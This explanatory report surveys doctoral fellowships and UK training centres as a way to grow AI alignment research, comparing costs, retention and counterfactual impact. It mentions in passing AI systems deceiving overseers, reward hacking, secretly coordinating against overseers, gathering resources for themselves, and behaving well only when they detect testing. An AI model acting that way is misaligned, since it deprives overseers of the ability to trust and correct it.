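# Doctoral Fellowships and Training Centres as a Long-Term Investment in AI Alignment Research

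## How doctoral funding becomes alignment research

Alignment research is the study of how to make artificial intelligence (AI) systems act as their developers and users intend, including when the systems are very capable. It is part of AI safety, the wider field of preventing harm from AI systems, which also covers deliberate misuse and the security of the systems. Governments, philanthropic foundations and AI companies fund alignment research. Some of their money goes to established groups as research grants, and some pays to train new researchers, mainly through the doctorate (PhD), the usual qualification for independent scientific work.

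Funding for research training takes several forms. A doctoral fellowship pays an individual PhD student's stipend (living allowance) and often tuition and research costs. A doctoral training centre is a university centre funded to recruit and train a new group of PhD students each year on one theme. In the UK it is called a Centre for Doctoral Training (CDT). A postdoctoral post is a fixed-term research job, usually of one to three years, for someone who already has a PhD. Short research programmes, such as MATS or the Anthropic Fellows Program, are mentored placements of weeks or months that award no degree.

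Alignment research is mostly a branch of machine learning. In *Whose Safety?*, Silva (2026) used language models to sort 69,290 papers accepted by ten leading AI conferences between 2020 and 2025, and found 2,182 on AI safety, defined fairly narrowly as aligning, interpreting or securing highly capable systems against misalignment, misuse and loss of control. Of these, 761 dealt with interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model. Another 422 were on red-teaming, or attacking a model to find its weaknesses, and 398 on training methods that change how a model behaves. Scalable oversight, the problem of supervising systems whose work people cannot easily check, accounted for 113. Only 14 papers were mainly about models that scheme or deceive. Silva was criticising the field for ignoring racial harm, but funders can also use the counts to see how far a typical "AI safety" paper can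 be from the problem a particular donor has in mind.

### How many people do this work

Nobody keeps a register of alignment researchers, so any count depends on the method used. In *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Roytburg and Miller (2025) gathered 102,329 papers from twelve AI conferences over 2020–2025. They kept those that matched a hand-made list of safety or ethics keywords and had a language model check the matches, which left 6,442 papers. In that set, 9,634 people had written only on safety, and only 1,233 of them had written two or more such papers.

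Roughly seven in eight of these authors appear only once. Some will be newcomers who will publish again, and others will be specialists in neighbouring subjects who helped with a single project. The 1,233 repeat authors are closer to what a funder would mean by the field. That count is too high in one respect, because Roytburg and Miller include work on the robustness and explainability of ordinary AI systems, which Silva puts in a separate class. It is too low in others, because they leave out preprints (papers posted online before or without peer review) and their data lack the 2025 proceedings of two of the largest conferences. They also put anyone whose papers touched on ethics too in a "mixed" class, which holds another 2,328 repeat authors. A reasonable guess is that between one thousand and a few thousand people have worked on technical AI safety, broadly defined, more than once. The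 number working full-time on alignment must be smaller, since two papers may take an author only a few months.

The field is also very young. Silva's ten conferences accepted 34 safety papers in 2020, or 0.5% of the total. The count rose to 160 in 2023 and to 1,282, or 6.4%, in 2025. Growth this fast leaves a field with many beginners and few experienced researchers. Someone with six years' experience today started at about the time of those 34 papers. Some experienced people move in from nearby fields such as computer security, which adds to the pool, but probably not by enough to supply a field whose paper count has grown nearly fortyfold.

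This is why a funder with a large budget soon runs short of experienced people before it runs short of money. A foundation can double its spending within a year, but it can't double the number of research leads, meaning researchers who can choose problems, design a programme of work and direct others. Higher salaries may attract a few from outside the field, but they mostly move existing leads between employers. More money for junior staff helps only while someone has time to guide them. Beyond that point, the field has reached its absorptive capacity, the amount of extra money it can spend before quality falls or costs rise sharply. Funding doctorates raises this capacity, but slowly.

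### What a PhD involves

In the United States, a PhD in computer science usually takes five to six years. Many students enter straight from a bachelor's degree, spend most of the first year or two on courses and exams, and then turn to research. Their income generally comes from a supervisor's research grants, teaching, or a fellowship. A student paid from a supervisor's grant works on whatever the grant is for, whereas a student with a fellowship can propose an alignment project if a supervisor will take it on.

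British doctorates are shorter than American ones. EPSRC, the UK's public funder for engineering and the physical sciences, reports in its review of doctoral education (EPSRC, 2021) that its awards last three to four years, and that four is standard in its training centres. Most of its students already have a master's-level degree, so they start research sooner, and they do less teaching and marking than American students. EPSRC pays the university, which recruits the students and passes on their stipends. It is the largest funder in its subjects, but it supports only 27% of the doctoral students in them. Universities support 24%, industry supports about 5%, and 23% of students pay for themselves.

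Funding a doctoral student costs little by the standards of AI. UKRI, the public body that includes EPSRC, sets a minimum stipend of £21,805 and a fee of £5,238 for 2026–27 in its *Guidance for training grant holders*. Four years at those rates come to about £108,000. Research costs are extra, and for alignment work they can include a lot of computing.

Every doctoral student produces a thesis, a long piece of research that makes an original contribution to knowledge. At least one supervisor, normally an academic, guides the work and makes sure it reaches doctoral standard. A good supervisor steers a beginner away from hopeless problems, reads drafts, and notices when an experiment does not show what the student thinks it does. EPSRC's students were mostly positive about their supervisors, but they described the relationship as unequal and said they were highly dependent on them. Because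 of this dependence, a place with a supervisor who knows little about alignment is worth much less to a funder of alignment research than a place with one who knows the subject, although the award costs the same.

After the doctorate, people who want a university research career commonly take one or more postdoctoral posts. Postdoctoral researchers work with far less guidance than students, often help to supervise students, and build the record they need for a permanent appointment. Funders can use these posts to bring in people who trained in another subject, since they have already completed their basic research training.

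### From money to research, and what drops out

Funding pays for an award that supports a student, who also needs a place with a supervisor. The student then does years of supervised research, earns a degree and takes a job. Some graduates who go into research eventually supervise students of their own. This can multiply the effect of the original funding, because one supervisor may train many students over a career. The process can lose people or effort at every step.

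The first loss, and the hardest to see, is funding students who would have done the same research without the award. The share who would not have done it is the counterfactual share, which can't be worked out from a list of award-holders. EPSRC's figures give an indirect hint. Students in its subjects are less likely to pay their own way than doctoral students in general (23% against 35%), while universities pay for a slightly larger share of them. The council infers that its money reduces self-funding and does not displace university or industry money. Less self-funding helps students, but some of them might have done the same research without an award. The comparison can't show how many, because the subjects may differ for other reasons.

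Some students withdraw. EPSRC found that 75% of the students it funds submit a thesis. Students in its training centres and on its industrial awards were marginally less likely to submit, and the anecdotal explanation was that companies had offered them jobs. This kind of withdrawal may not be a loss to the funder, because a student who leaves in the third year to do alignment research at a company is already doing the work the funding was meant to lead to.

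A change of topic is harder to see in the records, because the student still finishes and the funder counts a success. EPSRC's review praises doctoral projects because students have no fixed deliverables, so they can follow new directions and take on ideas too risky for an ordinary grant. The same freedom allows a project that began as a study of deceptive models to end as a general method for making models more accurate. A funder could forbid such changes, but it would lose some of the unexpected ideas that are one reason to fund students.

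Finally, some people leave the field. EPSRC reports that students' career intentions change a good deal during the doctorate, and new AI PhDs have many other job offers. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) reports that 65% of new AI PhDs in the United States and Canada went into industry in 2024. Those who go into industry may still work on alignment, since frontier companies, which train the most capable general AI models, employ alignment researchers as well as people who make the models more powerful. The relevant measure is therefore retention, the share of funded people still doing AI safety work a stated number of years later, whoever employs them.

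The number of awards is a poor guide to the number of researchers gained, because losses at each stage multiply. If a funder makes 100 awards, 50 of them to people who would not otherwise have done the work, and 75% of those 50 finish, 80% of the finishers stay on an alignment topic, and 60% of that group are still in AI safety five years later, the funder has added 18 researchers. Only the 75% comes from data, which covers British engineers and physical scientists in general; the other rates are invented for the example. The calculation also ignores students who drop out to take safety jobs. In this example, raising the share of awards that go to people who would not otherwise have done the work from 50% to 60% would add as many researchers as raising five-year retention from 60% to 72%.

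### Time and retention

Doctoral funding is a good use of money if the returns come soon enough to matter and the people trained stay in safety work.

Timing matters in any long training, but more so in AI because the field may change beyond recognition while a student is still enrolled. Whether the research arrives in time depends on the lag between a funding decision and the research it makes possible, and on AI timelines, which are forecasts of when AI will reach a defined level of capability. Forecasters do best to state these as probabilities spread over many years, because a single date hides their uncertainty. A funder who thinks very capable systems are likely within five years will want a short lag, while one who gives real weight to twenty years or more can wait for today's students to become supervisors.

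Doctoral students do research while they train, so some of the return on funding arrives well before they graduate. EPSRC found that students produced an average of 1.4 publications each during the doctorate. That average covers every subject the council funds, and machine learning students probably publish more because their field holds several conferences a year. A student who later leaves the field may already have written something that others use.

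These early papers are expensive, at least on EPSRC's figures. Its studentships yielded about 20 publications for each £1 million of stipends and fees, while its research grants yielded about 85 for each £1 million spent on staff. EPSRC expected a gap, since students need time to get started and mostly work alone, whereas a grant pays for a team. Publication counts also don't measure importance or separate the student's contribution from that of a supervisor who might have written a similar paper anyway. Still, a difference of about four to one is large, and a funder who wants papers in the next two or three years would do better to fund an established group, if one has spare capacity. The argument for funding a doctorate has to rest mostly on what the student does afterwards, with the papers as a partial return in the meantime.

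## Fellowships for doctoral students and postdocs

A doctoral fellowship funds a student directly and usually lets them choose their university, supervisor and project. This makes it quick to set up. A funder needs a call for applications and a few people able to judge them, and can make its first awards within a year. It still has to decide who may apply, what research qualifies, how much to pay and what to ask for in return. Philanthropic funders of AI safety have made these choices quite differently, and the choices affect both the cost of each award and the counterfactual share.

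### The Open Phil AI Fellowship

Open Philanthropy, a large American grantmaker now called Coefficient Giving, chose five classes of PhD students for its AI Fellowship between 2018 and 2022. According to UCSB GradPost's *The Open Phil AI Fellowship Now Accepting Applications* (2020), each fellow received a $40,000 stipend, $10,000 for research, and tuition and fees every year from selection to the end of the fifth year of the PhD. Students working on any AI topic could apply. The funder looked for academic excellence, technical knowledge and an interest in making "transformative AI" turn out well, by which it meant AI that changes civilisation as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did.

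Open Philanthropy asked very little of its fellows in return. They had no set project and could pursue whatever they thought most likely to improve the outcome of AI progress. Open Philanthropy suggested topics, mostly in alignment, including reward learning (teaching a system a goal too complex to write down), reliability in situations unlike those in a system's training, and interpretability. But it told applicants that these were only examples and that it expected them to find better ideas.

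The fellowship's broad brief produced a varied group of fellows. Open Philanthropy's 2018 class included Noam Brown, who had built the first AI system to beat top players at no-limit poker. The 2019 class included Aidan Gomez, who was looking for ways to scale neural networks towards trillions of parameters. Neither project is alignment research in the sense used here. None of the seven profiles from 2018 contains any form of the word "align", but seven of the eleven from 2022 do. The fellowship probably moved closer to alignment over those years, although the word also became more fashionable.

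The totals below come from Open Philanthropy's *Open Phil AI Fellowship*, and the averages follow by division.

| Class | Fellows | Applicants | Total | Average per fellow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 7 | more than 180 | $1,245,000 | $178,000 |
| 2019 | 8 | more than 175 | $2,325,000 | $291,000 |
| 2020 | 10 | more than 380 | $2,300,000 | $230,000 |
| 2021 | 4 | 397 | $1,000,000 | $250,000 |
| 2022 | 11 | not given | $1,840,000 | $167,000 |
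| All | 40 | | $8,710,000 | $218,000 |

These figures are estimates because tuition and exchange rates change over five years. The 2021 row is also uncertain because Open Philanthropy announced four fellows that year but profiled five people. Good Ventures' *Open Phil AI Fellowship*, a record of the same grant from the foundation that supplied most of Open Philanthropy's money, lists five fellows and $1.3 million. Open Philanthropy's total is $300,000 lower, which is about the size of one award, so perhaps one student dropped out and Open Philanthropy corrected the total without removing the profile. The overall average hardly changes either way, since 41 fellows and $9.01 million come to $220,000 each.

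The low average for 2022 is simpler to explain, because Open Philanthropy split the cost of five fellows equally with the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on large-scale risks from technology. If the $1.84 million counts only Open Philanthropy's half, it paid for the equivalent of 8.5 full awards, at about $216,000 each.

Even the average of $218,000 is less than a full doctorate would have cost on these terms, because five years of stipend and research money come to $250,000 before tuition. But most fellows did not need five years of support. Of the 41 people profiled, 35 had already started their PhDs, and one member of the 2022 class was in his fifth year. Some also studied at European universities with low fees.

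Covering all of a student's expenses at an expensive American university costs much more. In Open Philanthropy's *Global Catastrophic Risks Scholarships*, a separate grant from 2019, one PhD student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) received about $547,800 over four years for tuition, fees, healthcare and living costs, or about $137,000 a year. At $1.35 to the pound, that annual sum would pay for nearly four British students at UKRI's minimum rates, before research costs.

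Open Philanthropy lists no class after 2022 and does not explain in its grant records why the programme ended. The number of applicants roughly doubled between 2018 and 2021, so there was still demand. The fellowship was also small by the funder's present standards. MATS's *Coefficient Giving*, an advertisement for a placement with the funder's technical AI safety team, puts that team's grants at more than $150 million in 2025, about 17 times the cost of all five classes.

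### What Coefficient Giving pays for now

Doctoral students can still get money from the same funder through a general scheme, Coefficient Giving's *Career development and transition funding*. It supports people at any career stage, in any country, who want to work on reducing global catastrophic risks, especially those from AI and biology. It covers graduate degrees, postdocs, internships, independent study and time spent exploring a new career. The funder's examples include a final-year undergraduate who wants a master's or PhD in machine learning to do technical safety research, and a machine learning professor who wants a year's sabbatical to find a way into the field.

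Applying takes much less effort than entering a typical fellowship competition. Candidates submit a proposal and a personal statement of up to 250 words each, along with a rough budget, a CV and transcripts. The funder accepts applications all year and aims to review them within six weeks. In May 2026 it began several weeks of joint assessment with BlueDot Impact, which runs AI safety courses and its own career grants, but it kept the final decision.

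The scheme has no fixed number of awards. A doctoral applicant therefore has to meet the same standard as a lawyer moving into AI policy or an engineer retraining in information security, and nobody can say in advance how many PhDs the scheme will fund. Students also no longer join an annual class of fellows. The old fellowship aimed to build a community and planned to bring fellows together once or twice a year, which may have mattered to a student whose department had nobody else working on alignment.

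Coefficient Giving also closed its *Technology Policy Fellowship* and directed some of its applicants to career development funding. The two closures look like a move from separate fellowships towards one flexible scheme, although Coefficient Giving has not given that as its reason for ending the AI Fellowship. It also funds organisations that bring people into the field. In its *Open call* (2026), UC Santa Cruz forwarded to its science faculty an invitation to propose projects of this kind.

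### The Buterin fellowships

The Future of Life Institute's PhD fellowships are named after Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum. According to the institute's *Technical PhD Fellowships*, they cover tuition and fees for five years, with a possible extension, and provide a $40,000 annual stipend at universities in the United States, the UK and Canada, plus a $10,000 fund for research expenses. Oregon State University's notice to its own students, *AI Existential Safety PhD Fellowship 2026*, instead describes the stipend as whatever the student's PhD programme pays, up to $40,000. If the research fund is annual, a full award costs up to $250,000 before tuition, the same as five full years of the Open Phil fellowship.

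The institute defines qualifying research much more narrowly than Open Philanthropy did. It funds work on "AI existential safety", meaning research that analyses how AI could cause human extinction or a similarly permanent catastrophe, or that could help prevent one. Interpretability research qualifies to the extent that it helps people judge whether a system could behave catastrophically in new circumstances. Research on stopping systems from deceiving their overseers or gathering resources for themselves also qualifies. Work on preventing self-driving car crashes does not qualify, and neither does work on making AI systems more competent in general, unless the student has a coherent plan for applying it to existential risk. Several of the early Open Phil fellows would have had to explain how their research met this definition.

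People who have not yet started a PhD can apply if they plan to work on existential safety. Existing students can apply only if they would not otherwise have funding for such work. Shortlisted applicants can claim back the application fees for up to five PhD programmes. This small sum helps the institute reach people before they have chosen a university. Fellows choose their own university, and they pledge to donate half their pay if they soon join certain AI companies.

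The institute lists 15 doctoral fellows: eight from 2022, three from 2023, and two each from 2024 and 2025. Six of the 15 were at the University of California, Berkeley. The five whose costs Open Philanthropy shared in 2022 appear in both programmes' lists, so the two programmes together supported about 50 different people over eight years. That is few compared with the 1,233 repeat authors on AI safety whom Roytburg and Miller counted, although even one good supervisor among the 50 could train more researchers over time.

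The usual autumn round will not produce any new Buterin fellows in 2026. The Future of Life Institute announced in *Fellowships* that it would take no applications for any of its fellowships while it reassesses the programme and its direction. It gave no timetable or further reason. The pause also covers its postdoctoral awards and a smaller doctoral scheme on US-China relations over AI.

A pause in fellowship calls does the most harm to people who are about to apply for a PhD. Someone who misses the 2026 round may have accepted a place with a supervisor in another subject by the following year. A funder that wants a steady supply of doctoral students has to issue calls regularly as well as fund them generously.

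### The Cooperative AI PhD Fellowship

The Cooperative AI Foundation, a British charity, funds research on how AI systems and people with different goals can cooperate or come into conflict. Its doctoral fellowship is open to students anywhere in the world. In the call that closed in November 2025, the foundation offered selected fellows non-stipend support, and a few exceptional candidates also received up to $40,000 a year for living costs, for up to three years.

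This living support tops up existing stipends. A student with a $25,000 stipend receives $15,000, and one with a $40,000 stipend receives nothing towards living costs but can still have the other benefits. The foundation does this so that its money goes further. Over three years the first student would cost $45,000, about a fifth of the average Open Phil award.

The fellowship only partly overlaps with alignment research. The foundation generally won't consider work on aligning one AI system with one person, which is the standard form of the alignment problem. It prefers problems with several agents whose objectives differ. Some of these would be familiar to alignment researchers, such as detecting AI systems that secretly coordinate against their overseers. The foundation renews a scholarship each year only if the student is still working on cooperative AI, though the student may change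 the project planned before the PhD began.

The Cooperative AI Foundation chose 14 fellows from 240 applications, about one in 17, according to its *Announcing the 2026 Cooperative AI PhD Fellows*. The Open Phil fellowship was more competitive, taking about one in 80 to 100 applicants in 2021, depending on whether that class had five members or four. The Cooperative AI Foundation gives stipends only to "Scholars" who ranked in the top 1% of applicants, which would be two or three people out of 240. The other fellows receive annual budgets for conferences, computing, wellbeing and productivity, as well as invitations to events and access to the foundation's researchers.

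The offer has become less generous since the first round. In its 2024 call, the Cooperative AI Foundation offered to pay tuition on top of the $40,000 where a student needed it. Its latest call, *2027 Cooperative AI PhD Fellowship*, has a deadline of 20 December 2026. The summary mentions budgets for computing, conferences and wellbeing, and a research community, but no living stipend. A student without another source of income could not live on that. For a student whose university already pays a stipend, a computing budget may be more useful than a living stipend, since experiments on large models can cost more than a department will cover.

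### Postdoctoral posts

A postdoctoral award can bring a trained physicist or mathematician into alignment research within one to three years. They already know how to pick a question of manageable size, notice when a result is an artefact, and finish a paper. They usually also know the linear algebra, probability and programming that machine learning requires. They still need to learn how people train and test modern AI systems, and which alignment problems are open and which everyone who tried has failed to solve.

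Much of that can be learned quickly. Coefficient Giving gives the example of a recent physics PhD who spends six months on a self-guided machine learning course and interpretability projects. Physics is a fairly natural starting point for such work, because a neural network has a great many interacting parts and researchers try to explain how the whole system behaves. Daniel Kunin, a 2022 Open Phil fellow, was already using ideas from physics to study how neural networks learn.

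A two-year postdoc at $100,000 a year, including overheads, would total $200,000, which is close to the average Open Phil award. If the newcomer spends the first six months learning, the funder gets 18 months of work from an experienced scientist. A new American PhD student would still be finishing courses after two years. These costs are invented, and physicists vary a lot in how fast they adapt, but the postdoc would still start useful work sooner with most other numbers.

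The postdoc still needs a host who knows alignment well enough to correct beginner's mistakes. Without one, even a talented physicist can spend two years on a theory that doesn't address a real problem. Two years is also a short time to change fields and build a record that will win the next job, so some of these recruits will return to physics or take other work in AI. A sabbatical for an established professor carries less of this risk because the professor keeps a permanent job. If the move succeeds, the professor can soon supervise several students, which helps with the shortage of research leads.

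There are fewer of these awards than one would expect given the case for them. Coefficient Giving funds postdocs through its general scheme. The Future of Life Institute ran a dedicated postdoctoral fellowship, with a last deadline of 5 January 2026, but it is now paused.

### How much difference an award makes

Students strong enough to win one of these fellowships can usually find other money. The 35 Open Phil fellows who had already begun their PhDs did not need the award to get a place, although some may have needed it to stay. At least 23 of the 41 fellows were at Berkeley or Stanford, where computer science departments normally support their doctoral students. Clare Lyle, a 2020 fellow, was at Oxford on a Rhodes Scholarship, and Lydia Liu, a 2019 fellow, had also won a fellowship from Microsoft. In *Open Phil AI Fellowship*, the call for the 2022 class, Bergal (2021) welcomed applications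 from students who already had funding.

The award may still change such a student's research topic if it replaces a supervisor's grant tied to another subject. The effect is likely largest in a department where someone is willing to supervise alignment work but has no grant for it. It is probably small in a group that already specialises in alignment. Two of the 2022 fellows, for instance, were already working with David Krueger at Cambridge, and one named alignment as his main interest.

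An award can also free a student from teaching. A teaching assistant at an American university may work up to 20 hours a week, so release from two 15-week semesters gives back up to 600 hours, or about a third of a working year. If the student would have done alignment research anyway, the award adds only this time, which is worthwhile but far less than a whole new researcher would add.

Sometimes the award changes nothing for the student but helps somebody else. A supervisor who no longer has to pay one student from a grant can use that money to take on another. If the group works on alignment, the fellowship may have added an alignment researcher who appears in no list of fellows. If the group works on something else, the funder has in effect subsidised that subject.

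The cost of each added researcher is the cost of an award divided by the counterfactual share, which is the share of awards that add a researcher. At $218,000 an award, a share of 50% gives $436,000 for each added researcher, and a share of 10% gives nearly $2.2 million. A $45,000 top-up would match the full fellowship at 50% if it added a researcher in only about one case in ten. Top-ups probably do have a lower share, because the recipient already has a stipend, but it is much less obvious that their share is five times lower.

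Choosing the best applicants tends to reduce the counterfactual share. A funder that picks four or five people out of 397 on academic excellence will pick those with the most offers from elsewhere. The applicant ranked thirtieth is more likely to need the money, but is also likely to be a somewhat weaker researcher. If alignment depends on a handful of exceptional people, the funder should still choose from the top and accept that many awards change little. If it depends more on having enough competent people, the funder should give need considerable weight. Nobody has settled which is true, and a funder's view on this question should affect its selection more than it usually seems to.

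Both Coefficient Giving and the Future of Life Institute now try to screen for need. Coefficient Giving wants to support people who can't find enough money elsewhere, or whose other funding restricts their research or requires them to teach, and it may turn down a promising applicant who has equivalent support. The rule is sensible but hard to enforce. Many people apply for fellowships before universities have made them offers, so they don't yet know what other funding they could get. A university may also withdraw its own stipend once a student wins outside money, so that the award only replaces what the university would have paid. Coefficient Giving partly addresses this by asking recipients to report other income and reserving the right to change the grant.

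Some recipients have described what they would have done without the money. Cecil Abungu, who studied law and AI at Cambridge with Coefficient Giving's support, thought he would probably have had to do other work to finance his PhD. Bryce Cai used a grant to move towards technical AI safety, which led to a job testing AI systems for biological risks. He estimated that without the grant he would still have made the transition, but it would have taken several months longer. However, the funder chose which stories to publish, and people are poor judges of what they would have done otherwise.

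A comparison with unsuccessful applicants would be better evidence. The funder could rank its applicants and check, a few years later, how many of those just above and just below the cutoff are doing alignment research. Because the two groups were about equally good at the start, most of the difference between them would be due to the award. But AI safety fellowships support very few people. If 28 of 40 fellows and 20 of 40 near misses stayed in the field, the difference would be 20 percentage points with a margin of error of about 21 points, so the true effect could be zero.

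General fellowships offer bigger samples. The US National Science Foundation usually awards more than a thousand Graduate Research Fellowships a year to students across the sciences, and it publishes a list of honourable mentions who could serve as the comparison group. One of the 2026 Cooperative AI fellows already held this award. But a result for chemists and biologists would be only a rough guide to AI, because AI students have unusually good alternatives at companies and in well-funded university groups.

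A cheaper method, open to any funder, is to follow up with rejected applicants. Open Philanthropy turned away more than 390 in 2021. Emailing the best 50 a year later to ask what they were working on and who was paying for it would have shown how many had found other money for the same research.

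## Doctoral training centres

While a fellowship committee chooses people one at a time, the funder of a doctoral training centre mostly chooses a theme and a team of academics, who then pick fifty or sixty students over the following years. UKRI funded 16 such centres in AI from 2019 and another 12 from 2024. A few have words like "safe" or "trustworthy" in their names, but most students at those centres don't work on alignment.

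### How a centre works

In the latest competition for centres, UKRI let each university lead at most two bids and asked for an outline followed by a full proposal. UKRI (2023) shortlisted 32 outlines, and 12 of those bids won. Bidders could improve a proposal between the two stages but had to stay within the scope of the outline. Each grant lasts eight and a half years, enough to train five annual intakes of students for four years each. A theme that a university proposed in February 2023 will therefore still shape the training of students who start in autumn 2028.

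The main thing a centre offers that a fellowship usually doesn't is a yearly cohort of students. UKRI expects at least ten students in each cohort. The students take assessed courses together, often mostly in the first year, and keep meeting while they work on their own projects. STAI CDT's *PhD programme*, which describes the Centre for Doctoral Training in Safe and Trusted AI in London, lists shared lab space, an annual retreat, a group project and a hackathon built around problems from companies.

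Students commonly have two supervisors, sometimes from different subjects. UKRI wants each bid to have 20 to 40 potential supervisors, most of them with international reputations and experience of supervising doctorates. A fellowship requires far less, since a fellow needs only one suitable, willing supervisor.

Companies, charities and public bodies join as partners, setting problems, hosting placements and paying for some of the students. UKRI's money must cover at least half the cost of each studentship it supports, and partners can cover the rest. A donor interested in alignment could therefore fund half of a four-year studentship for about £54,000 in stipend and fees at UKRI's minimum rates, and the centre's grant would already be paying for the courses and administrators. The donor would still need to find a centre with someone able to supervise the project.

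The table below shows roughly what the two rounds of AI centres cost. The first row comes from the University of Bath's *Bath trains new generation of leaders in accountable, responsible and transparent AI* (2019). The second comes from UKRI, except for the 2024 student number, which assumes 50 students at each centre, the minimum UKRI expected. The last column is calculated by division.

| First students | Centres | Planned students | UKRI money | Universities and partners | UKRI money per student |
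|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 16 | 1,000 | £100 million | £101 million | £100,000 |
| 2024 | 12 | at least 600 | £117 million | £110 million | up to £195,000 |

An average centre received £6.25 million from UKRI in the first round and £9.75 million in the second, which gives a rough idea of what the three centres below cost. The rise per student is smaller than it looks, because some of the newer centres plan to train 60 students and UKRI added an allowance for inflation. The partners' share includes help in kind, such as the use of facilities, so it can't all be spent on students. In the second round UKRI would not pay for supervisors' time or university buildings, so universities have to find that money elsewhere.

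### Safe and Trusted AI, ART-AI and SAINTS

King's College London runs the centre in Safe and Trusted AI (STAI CDT) with Imperial College London, and took its first students in 2019. They built it on symbolic AI, in which programmers represent knowledge as explicit statements and rules that a program can reason with. A neural network instead stores what it learns from data in millions or billions of numbers. People can read symbolic rules, and can sometimes prove that a system following them will never take a particular forbidden action. STAI CDT calls a system safe when "we can provide some assurance about the correctness of its behaviour", a definition that covers alignment as well as much ordinary software engineering.

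STAI CDT's early cohorts were small. The centre lists 11 students in its first cohort and 10 in its third, and *UKRI CDT in Safe and Trusted AI Welcomes its Second Cohort* (2020) reports 11 in the second. The fifth cohort had 20. Industry has committed more than £1 million to the centre.

STAI CDT announces its graduates individually, so its announcements don't give a completion rate. The first graduate, Patrick Henriksen, wrote his thesis on verifying, training and repairing neural networks. Mackenzie Jorgensen wrote on reducing the harm AI does in social settings, and Avinash Kori on visual reasoning. Another student, Richard Willis, went on to study the cooperative behaviour of AI systems in a postdoctoral post funded by the UK AI Security Institute, the government body that studies the risks of advanced AI.

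The University of Bath's centre in Accountable, Responsible and Transparent AI (ART-AI) also began in 2019 and planned to train at least 60 students. Bath wanted engineers, social scientists and policy specialists alongside computer scientists. The centre's more than 30 partners included the Financial Conduct Authority, Rolls-Royce and the Church of England. According to the centre's *ART-AI Annual Report 2023-2024*, the first students submitted their theses that year.

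ART-AI CDT's *ART-AI students graduate!* names nine alumni and describes the research of five. Joe Goodier developed ways to recognise medical images unlike those a system has seen. Jack E. Saunders taught delivery drones to avoid collisions. Andy Evans studied how AI changes the skills that workplaces need, Damien Ziubroniewicz worked on fairness in machine learning, and Jack R. Saunders animated faces from recorded speech. The centre's director, Eamonn O'Neill, writes in the *ART-AI Annual Report 2024-2025* that graduates are doing well in both industry and academia, though funders can't tell from this how many still work on safety.

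The University of York's centre, SAINTS, took its first cohort in 2024/25, so it will have no graduates before about 2028. It plans to train 60 researchers in the safety assurance of autonomous systems, such as self-driving cars or software that screens patients for cancer. Safety assurance means gathering evidence that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use, and presenting that evidence as an argument that a regulator or an independent engineer can check. The centre is especially interested in systems that keep changing after people start to use them. It describes itself as the UK's first multidisciplinary PhD programme devoted solely to the safety of AI. Its supervisors come from law, philosophy, sociology and health sciences as well as computing.

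### How much of it is alignment research

The topics of STAI CDT's students give a rough measure of its focus on alignment. The centre's short profiles of its first cohort, its third cohort and a later group cover 33 people, six of whom name a subject plainly close to alignment. Two in the first cohort were working on value alignment, the problem of getting an AI system to act on human values, and one in the third was interested in AI alignment more generally. In the later group, two were working on mechanistic interpretability, the study of how neural networks work internally, and one was studying reward hacking, where a system finds a way to score well without doing what its designers wanted.

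A broader count would include students who verify neural networks, prevent learning systems from taking dangerous actions while they explore, or try to make recommender systems serve society's interests, bringing the total to about 12 of the 33. The rest work on topics such as crime prediction, marking students' work and explaining a robot's decisions to its users. Some of this research is useful for safety in the wider sense, but a donor who wanted to fund alignment researchers would not have chosen it.

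At the first round's average of £100,000 in UKRI funding per student, each alignment student would have cost about £550,000 by the strict count and £275,000 by the generous one. These figures estimate what an alignment funder would pay per alignment student if it copied the centre without changing the theme. They are not a criticism of UKRI's spending, since UKRI was trying to train people for the whole British economy. The estimates are rough because two cohorts are missing, students change topic, and at least one of the six had only an "aligned" place. UKRI uses that term for students who join in a centre's activities but get their funding elsewhere, whether or not they work on alignment.

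ART-AI comes out lower because none of the five graduates' projects is alignment research in the sense used here. Goodier's is the closest, because a system that recognises unfamiliar inputs could ask for help when it might otherwise guess badly, which alignment researchers also want. But the project concerns medical images, a very different setting from a language model that can write its own plans.

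SAINTS is harder to judge because its value depends on whether safety assurance can be extended to frontier models. Its director, Ibrahim Habli, is optimistic about AI in general. He argues in Lloyd's Register Foundation's *Doctoral Training Centre for next generation of Safe AI experts* that systems and methods for dealing with safety already exist, so "we don't need to reinvent the wheel". This seems right for a cancer screening system, because engineers can list the ways it might hurt a patient, test how often each happens and decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable.

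Safety engineers have much less to start from with a frontier model. It has no single use, so nobody can list all the harms in advance, and a capable model may behave well during a test because it detects that it is being tested. An assurance argument for such a model would need evidence about the model's goals, and producing that evidence is an unsolved problem in alignment. Safety engineering and alignment research could still help each other. The UK AI Security Institute has studied whether safety cases, the structured arguments that York's engineers write for other machines, could work for frontier AI. A SAINTS graduate would know how such an argument can go wrong, which most machine learning researchers have never had to learn.

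It is doubtful that many SAINTS students take that route, judging by the centre's 35 partners. The partners it names include Jaguar Land Rover, BAE Systems, the Health and Safety Executive and several parts of the National Health Service, but no frontier company. Students who spend a placement with a car maker or a medical regulator will probably build careers making cars or medicine safer.

#### The case for breadth

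These centres chose breadth deliberately. Bath argues that people make bad decisions about AI when the experts understand only the technology and everyone else understands only the consequences, so it trains what O'Neill calls "specialists with perspectives". York makes a more specific argument in its bid. A system that was safe when installed can become dangerous without any change to its code, when hospitals change their procedures or drivers come to rely on automation they once watched closely, and someone who studies only the code will miss this.

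Both arguments are good when applied to AI safety as a whole, but weaker for alignment, where the main shortage is of people who can run difficult experiments on large models. When UKRI (2022) brought together representatives of the first 16 centres, even they warned that students could lose core AI skills in a push for multidisciplinary research "for the sake of it".

UKRI's rules also favour broad themes. Few universities could name 20 experienced supervisors in alignment, even with a partner. They can reach that number by adding colleagues in robotics, verification, ethics and law. Those colleagues will propose projects in their own subjects. A centre with a narrow theme would need either far fewer students or an exemption from the usual size.

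A centre's theme doesn't determine what each student researches. *Lucy Farnik*, a student profile from the University of Bristol's centre in Interactive AI, lists Farnik's interests as mechanistic interpretability and the evaluation of models. Her centre has no special commitment to safety, but her project would fit well in an alignment group. The London students have also made connections outside their official theme, by helping to organise a workshop on safe and trustworthy AI in 2022. Imperial College London's *Safe and Trustworthy AI Workshop 2022* (2022) records that STAI CDT supported the workshop and that the Long-Term Future Fund, a philanthropic fund that has made many grants for AI safety, supported the prize for the best posters. An alignment funder seeking students should probably search all 28 centres and give little weight to their titles.

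### Evidence on the cohort model

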